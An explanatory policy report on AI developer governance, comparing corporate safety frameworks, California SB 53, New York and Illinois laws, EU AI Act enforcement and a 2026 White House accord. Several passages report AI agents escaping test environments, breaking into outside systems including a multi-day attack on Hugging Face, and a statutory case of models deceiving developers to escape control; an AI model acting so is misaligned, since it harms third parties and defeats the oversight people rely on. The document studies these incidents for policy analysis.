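- Under SpaceX's rules, only Musk can in effect dismiss Musk, as Fortune (2026) put it.
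- A shareholder needs 3% of the company to bring a derivative suit, the limit that Texas law allows. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* puts such a stake at roughly $37 billion. Fortune, using a higher valuation, thought that only Musk himself was likely to own enough.
- Investors must take securities claims to arbitration. A buyer who thought that SpaceX had misdescribed the dangers of xAI's models could not put the case to a court, as investors have done under the 1933 Act.

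A founder with this much control can also be cautious more easily than a board can. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and he could withdraw Grok, xAI's model, without persuading anyone else. But if he judges a risk wrongly, nobody in the company can correct him.

### Three safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta and xAI joined other developers in promising to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. Google had published a safety framework a few days before the summit, Meta and xAI published theirs later, and all three have since revised them. The table compares the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April, and the version of xAI's framework (2026) that took effect on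 30 June.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer | Nobody named |
| Whether a halt is promised | No public release until the remaining risk is acceptable, but no general promise to stop development | No release or further development of a "critical" model until safeguards reduce the risk | No development, release or use unless xAI finds the risk acceptable |
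| Whether outsiders check | Outside experts help "as needed" | Outside experts help "where appropriate"; Meta publishes a report with each major release | Not on safety decisions |
| How the text may change | Yearly review; internal bodies look at the new version | Yearly review; the Director of Alignment and Risk handles updates | xAI reviews it periodically and may change its approach |

Google's framework is vague about who makes safety decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes several improvements, including an earlier warning level for dangerous capabilities. But the reviewer could not tell from the framework who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 had at least named the councils that would approve the company's response to a dangerous model.

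Meta does name the responsible officers, which makes it easier to know whom to blame. It is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. The weakness of this procedure is that reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as well as to an internal compliance team, so an employee who thinks those two officers approved an unsafe model would be complaining to them. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no vote on a release.

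Meta's first framework called for stopping development of a critical model, but the new version replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations". The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Meta still promises not to continue until its safeguards work. Meta also promises to protect such a model from theft, but only as far as is "commercially practicable".

Google's conditions have wider gaps. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Google requires safeguards against misuse before a public release, but not before using the model internally or developing it further. Like OpenAI, Google considers rivals' models when it judges its own, and may conclude that its model adds little danger if a similar one with few safeguards is already public. It can also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it thinks the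 benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

xAI's promise is the broadest of the three, since it covers development, release and use. But the June text gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable and does not say who judges it. The version that xAI (2025) published in August of that year did include numerical limits, which is probably how a journalist could tell that the company had broken them. By the end of September, as Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported, xAI had already done so. At that time nobody outside the company could penalise it.

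### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta had already tried to limit its managers' discretion over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019, after several scandals, it created the Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, and funded it through a separate trust. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta has promised to carry out the board's decision on that post. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond publicly but does not have to accept them.

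Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations, at least in part.

The board's best-known case shows that it could make Facebook follow its own rules, but that Facebook still decided the penalty. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board agreed with the suspension but objected to its indefinite length, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty, and gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

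The board has no such power over larger decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board had no vote on these changes, which affected far more posts than all its rulings together, and could only criticise Meta afterwards for acting too hastily.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies with more independence. They recommend that each body have funding the company cannot take back, fixed-term members whom the company can remove only for good cause, and a duty to publish its decisions with reasons. The company would have to carry out some decisions and respond publicly to the rest. They criticise Anthropic's trust for its secrecy and its one-year terms. They think legislation is necessary but too slow to be enough.

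Their advice on independence applies well to AI, but two parts of the board's work would be hard to copy. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas holding back a model can cost a company billions of dollars, so managers would have a much stronger reason to ignore or abolish a board that required it. The board also judges Meta by international human rights law, which Meta did not write and cannot change. No comparable law sets out how dangerous an AI model may be, so an AI oversight board would have to rely on the company's own framework.

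### How the plans score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much these frameworks commit companies to do. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving some criteria more weight than others. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

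Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which is higher than any actual score because no company was best on every criterion.

The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Governance is the easiest part to improve without new science, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor at any time. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

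These scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its framework suggests. SaferAI staff also helped to write the standard they applied, and companies might reasonably answer that a young industry cannot yet measure its risks as nuclear engineers do. Several of the frameworks have changed since. But the finding about vague language matters whatever the merits of the standard, because if a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, nobody can show that it broke the promise.

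In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta but not xAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

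A zero there means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Some of those companies may protect their models well but say little about it, since publishing the details could help attackers. An outside inspector could check their security without disclosing those details, but the commitments did not provide for one.

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence that the institute had collected up to 3 June, including test results, reported incidents, published policies and companies' answers to a survey. The index therefore covers some conduct as well as documents. These are the grades for five of the companies, on the American scale from A to F:

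| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Preparation for existential risks | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

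Anthropic and OpenAI, which have special structures, scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which do not. This is weak evidence that the structures work, because the governance grade partly rewards having one. Google DeepMind, an ordinary subsidiary, matched Anthropic and OpenAI on risk assessment, the category least affected by legal form. Meta and xAI, also under ordinary company control, did much worse, so the attitude of the people in charge probably matters at least as much as the type of company.

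The reviewers based their conduct grades partly on events. They marked xAI down over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it, which may discourage others from reporting dangers.

The index has weaknesses. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. xAI did not answer the survey. Its grade for safety frameworks is based on the August 2025 version of its framework, although xAI (2025) had replaced that version in December to comply with a new California law.

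A company can also avoid breaking its promises by weakening them first. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a published record of changes and reasons. If a company made ten promises, deleted the three it was about to break and kept the other seven, it would score 100% in a study of its compliance.

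## Laws that hold developers to their own safety plans, in California and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety plans. Each company writes its plan and can change it, so it can still delete a promise that it is about to break. The European Union's AI Act regulates the danger more directly by requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company's plan is mainly its way of showing that it does so.

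Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a more workable approach, and their proposals became the basis of SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

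### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which also have revenue above $500 million a year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could therefore train a very powerful model without publishing a safety plan. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller developers might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

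The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The table lists what large developers must do about these risks and what their managers still decide.

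| Subject | What the company must do | What its managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Which capabilities count as dangerous, which safeguards to use, and how much risk to accept |
| Changes to the framework | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Whether to change it, and when |
| Transparency report | Publish it by the time a new model comes out, with a summary of the risk assessment | Which tests to run, who runs them, and whether to release the model |
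| Use inside the company | Send the state summaries of the risks | How to assess those risks |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |
| Employees who report dangers | Give them an anonymous channel and do not punish them | How to respond to what they report |

According to Brookings, the framework has to address subjects including national and international standards, outside assessment, internal governance, protection of unreleased models against theft, and plans for responding to incidents. But the company only has to describe how it approaches each one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these safety plans.

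Incident reports and the summaries about internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the summaries confidential. Incidents that pose an imminent danger go to whichever authority is best placed to act, such as the police, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack.

Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with sales of $40 billion a year takes in about every 13 minutes. An employee whom the company punishes for reporting a danger can also sue, but the Act gives people injured by a model no right to sue. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million during the bill's passage, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and allowed a company to defend a false statement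 by showing that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

Even a small fine can matter to a company that wants to avoid a public finding that it broke the law. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its safety plan with no legal consequence, as xAI did in September 2025.

A law that holds developers to their own safety plans gives them a reason to promise less. An attorney general can much more easily prove that a company broke a promise to have three outside teams test a model than a promise to use outside testers "where appropriate", the phrase in Meta's framework. xAI dropped the numerical limits from its framework, which is the sort of change one would expect from this incentive, though the company may have had other reasons.

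Companies can also keep a promise out of the law's reach by putting it in a different document. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for their legal duties and another, more ambitious one that they call voluntary. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it did nothing to prevent this. The attorney general might still argue that a company misled the public about a voluntary promise, but the state would not need SB 53 to do so.

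### The evidence dilemma

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's decision not to set safety standards itself. They argue that AI changes so fast that legislators face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check what the companies say. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom consulted after his veto.

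The first half of the dilemma is real, as OpenAI found when its models reached the thresholds it had set. The second half is a harder problem for SB 53, because waiting for evidence can mean waiting until people die, as happened with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. The "trust but verify" approach avoids this only if companies disclose warning signs before anyone is hurt and somebody can tell when they have not.

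The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the second condition does not hold. It says the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

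Singer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and so might improve very quickly. The last poses the most serious problem for their argument, because learning from incidents takes time, and if AI starts to improve itself there may be little time between the first warning and a disaster. They also regard some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

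Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in these choices. Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. These moves don't make the reasoning wrong, but they are a reminder that few people have the expertise for this verification and that AI developers also want to hire them.

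### California's first year

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account. SB 53 was supposed to alert the state to incidents like this, but OpenAI probably did not have to report it. CalMatters explains that the duty covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and nobody was hurt. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met those conditions.

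The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first yearly summary, which will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing and had disclosed only 27 publicly. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from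 Hugging Face.

The title page of the complaint cites two older California laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and not SB 53. The state may still rely on SB 53 indirectly, since the unfair competition law covers any "unlawful" business practice. But the older laws are more useful to the state. They let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to hand over profits, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. There is also no overall cap on penalties, although each defendant faces only $2,500 per violation. The state has sued both OpenAI's foundation and its business, so 200 violations by each would cost $1 million in total, as much as the largest single fine under SB 53. California courts have often counted violations by the number of people a company misled.

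California complains that it has learned little even with a subpoena. It alleges that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins. No court has yet tested the allegations.

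California does not seem to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 itself by early December 2026. A year without penalties does not prove that companies obeyed the law, because the state has no routine way to check.

By then Newsom had decided the law was too weak. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes, and they reported on 16 November, the day of Bonta's suit. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards, companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees. Officials could also order a company to shut down a model at once. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent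 catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The company could challenge the order in court.

The legislature can take up or ignore these recommendations after it returns on 7 December. They would move some safety decisions out of the company for the first time. Under SB 53 as it stands, California can fine a developer for departing from its plan but has no power to rule that the plan is inadequate.

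### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's approach and added to it. Some federal proposals would override all three laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
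| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, and its computing power and revenue thresholds now match California's. The main difference is a new office with the power to write rules in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will file a statement with the department, including ownership details if they are privately held, and will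 pay fees to cover its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. New York will therefore have permanent staff to supervise these companies without drawing on general state funds. As in California, an injured person cannot sue under the Act.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, after the state senate passed it 52 to 5. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. This requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond those states' laws.

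A compliance audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, but a company with a weak plan can pass easily. The yearly check that Anthropic already commissions on its own procedures has a similar limit. An audit should still catch broken promises that an attorney general would never hear about, and staff probably keep better records if they know an auditor is coming.

The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that served McKesson & Robbins's shareholders badly in the 1930s. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. In September 2026 California passed one law that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and another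 that sets up a framework for outside audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to have audits.

### Europe's duties for the most advanced models

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks. All these developers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

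The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the Union's executive. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

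Unlike California's SB 53, which requires a company to do what its plan says, these European duties require it to reduce the risk. A company that faithfully follows a poor plan may therefore still be breaking European law.

The statute does not specify how much risk reduction is enough. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can point to the code to show that they meet their legal duties, while others have to show it some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

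A signatory must write a safety and security framework that contains:

- levels of risk, with reasons for where it draws the lines, and the safeguards it will need at each level
- the points in a model's development at which it will run extra tests
- an estimate of when it expects its models to reach the next level
- an account of who in the company is responsible for each risk, and of whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions to go ahead
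- the procedure for changing the framework

The company must cover four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. For each new model, it also sends a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The second exception could become a loophole while so few evaluators exist, although a company that uses it must tell the AI Office.

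Managers keep a good deal of discretion in the European Union too, because the company still proposes its own levels of risk, though it proposes them to an office that can disagree. The incident rules also leave managers less discretion than California's do. A signatory must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anybody was hurt.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission counts most of the relevant developers as signatories.

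### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these duties. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). For the company with $40 billion of sales, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

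The Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not weaken these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, and it banned some sexual-image generators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that enforcement against model developers began on the original date. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendment was still under negotiation, predicted this.

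Within four weeks, the AI Office had used its power to demand information. On 29 August it sent formal requests to developers of advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

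In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins there had been over the summer, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. The Commission has not fined any model developer so far.

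Anthropic and OpenAI have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model gets out and affects the European market.

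This position is sensible as policy, since a company should not escape the rules because the model that did the damage was unfinished. It is odd as law, because the duty is to assess a risk and reduce it in advance, and on the official's reading the duty would begin only when it was too late to perform it. The Commission would do better to argue that a company with models on the European market must manage the risks of developing their successors. The code supports that argument, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A European court may have to decide the question. SB 53 is clearer on this point, as it expressly covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally.

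The Commission may also lack the staff for the job. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists does help the office, and the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fining an American company would also have political consequences, because President Trump has repeatedly accused the Union of using its technology laws against American firms.

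The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. These talks can work well when both sides know the powers are real, but they happen in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its plans because of them.

### Weakening a plan the day before a release

Suppose it is June 2028, when all these laws will be in force unless Congress has overridden the state ones. A developer with $40 billion of sales has signed the European code. In its safety framework, the developer promises not to release a model with strong hacking abilities until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Its new model has such abilities, the outside tests would take six weeks, and a rival is about to launch. On 10 June the managers delete the promise, and on 11 June they release the model in America and Europe.

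In California, it was probably legal for the managers to change the framework before releasing the model on 11 June. The company must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change by 10 July, 29 days after the release. It must publish its transparency report with the model and state truthfully how far outsiders took part in the risk assessment, so an attentive reader could notice the change on the first day. If the managers had released the model on 11 June and changed the framework on 12 June, they would have broken the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

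The attorney general might still have a case over the change of 10 June. The state could argue that the company must follow its published framework, which remains the old one until the new one is out. The company would answer that the 30 days exist to let it change the framework before publishing the new version. No court has ruled on this. If the company went on advertising its outside tests after 10 June, the state would have a simpler claim that the company had misled the public.

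New York's duties are similar, though the new office there might use its rulemaking power to require earlier notice. In Illinois, an auditor would examine the episode sometime in the following year. The auditor would certainly object if the release had come before the change, but could hardly object to a change that the company made and published properly.

In Europe the company must send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days, with an explanation. Deleting the promise does not help the company much, because its duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks comes from the AI Act, not its own plan. The code also requires outside evaluators, and its exceptions do not cover a launch date or competition from a rival. The company would have to persuade the AI Office that the model was safe enough without the tests.

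| | Is the change itself allowed? | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, with reasons published within 30 days | Attorney general | Seek up to $1 million if the company broke the framework that applied at the time |
| New York | Probably, on similar terms | Attorney general and the new office | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Illinois | Probably | An outside auditor, then the attorney general | Report a breach; seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
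| European Union | Only if the company still reduces the risk adequately | European Commission | Test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to $1.2 billion |

None of these authorities would have to approve the release beforehand, and none would necessarily know about the missing tests until the model was on sale. A worried employee could tell them sooner, since the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers and the AI Office has a confidential channel for them. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection of its own. Without such a tip, the Commission would have to ask questions, wait for the answers and decide whether to proceed. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission did not send OpenAI its questions until October or receive the replies until late November. A company that skipped six weeks of testing could finish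 the tests and sell the model for months before any regulator reached a decision.

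## The White House accord of September 2026 and the planned industry standards body

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page statement at the White House supporting outside audits of AI developers' safety controls. No American law will require such audits until Illinois's requirement takes effect in 2028, so on this point the companies went further than California's legislature did. But the accord is voluntary, and no official can fine a company for ignoring it.

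### The summer before the accord

Three of the six companies had already admitted that their models had got out of tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious case. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

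Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported him.

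Scripps News reported that Amodei also proposed placing outside watchdogs inside the companies. An evaluator who works alongside the staff can notice trouble in time to stop it, whereas an auditor who visits once a year mostly depends on what the staff wrote down.

Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia called the alarm irresponsible, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". So the people who met at the White House did not agree that there was an emergency, which probably helps explain why they signed such a short and loose text.

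### Four layers of controls

Trump signed the accord with Huang, Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord set out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but left much about each layer undecided.

| Layer | What the company should do | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
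| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways | How much risk is acceptable |
| Internal checking team | Find out whether the controls work, and see that someone fixes the faults | Who appoints the team and who can dismiss it |
| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls and monitoring work | Who qualifies, which tests to use, and whether anyone outside the company sees the results |
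| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that someone fixes the faults | Who counts as independent, and what the committee must do about a serious danger |

The National Law Review notes that banks and listed companies already use this pattern. It also argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

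The accord is cautiously worded. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the layers and say that over time it "may make sense to codify" them. They named no agency to supervise the companies and no penalty for falling short. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

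The outside auditor could matter most, but each company may choose and pay its own and keep the report private. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this kind of gap a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that reserved the work for accredited firms, but the McKesson & Robbins fraud showed that she is right to ask.

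### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when White House officials met the signatories and set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
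- By the same date each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Anyone can now ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, which is an improvement. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so it could meet every deadline with standards that are too low.

AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large laboratories, argues that the accord changes nothing because every signatory already has all four layers. This is partly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have board safety committees and use outside evaluators. It is much less true of xAI, whose framework provides for no outside check on its safety decisions. Fully following the accord would change xAI's practices considerably.

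Anthropic and OpenAI made further promises in November, when they signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was not clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that King Charles launched another voluntary pledge, Britain's Dumfries House Principles, on 4 December, and that its backers did not intend it as regulation.

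### Whether anyone can enforce it

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin argues that a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" will not slow anyone down until the losses from safety failures exceed the gains from racing ahead. Martin used to negotiate agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks.

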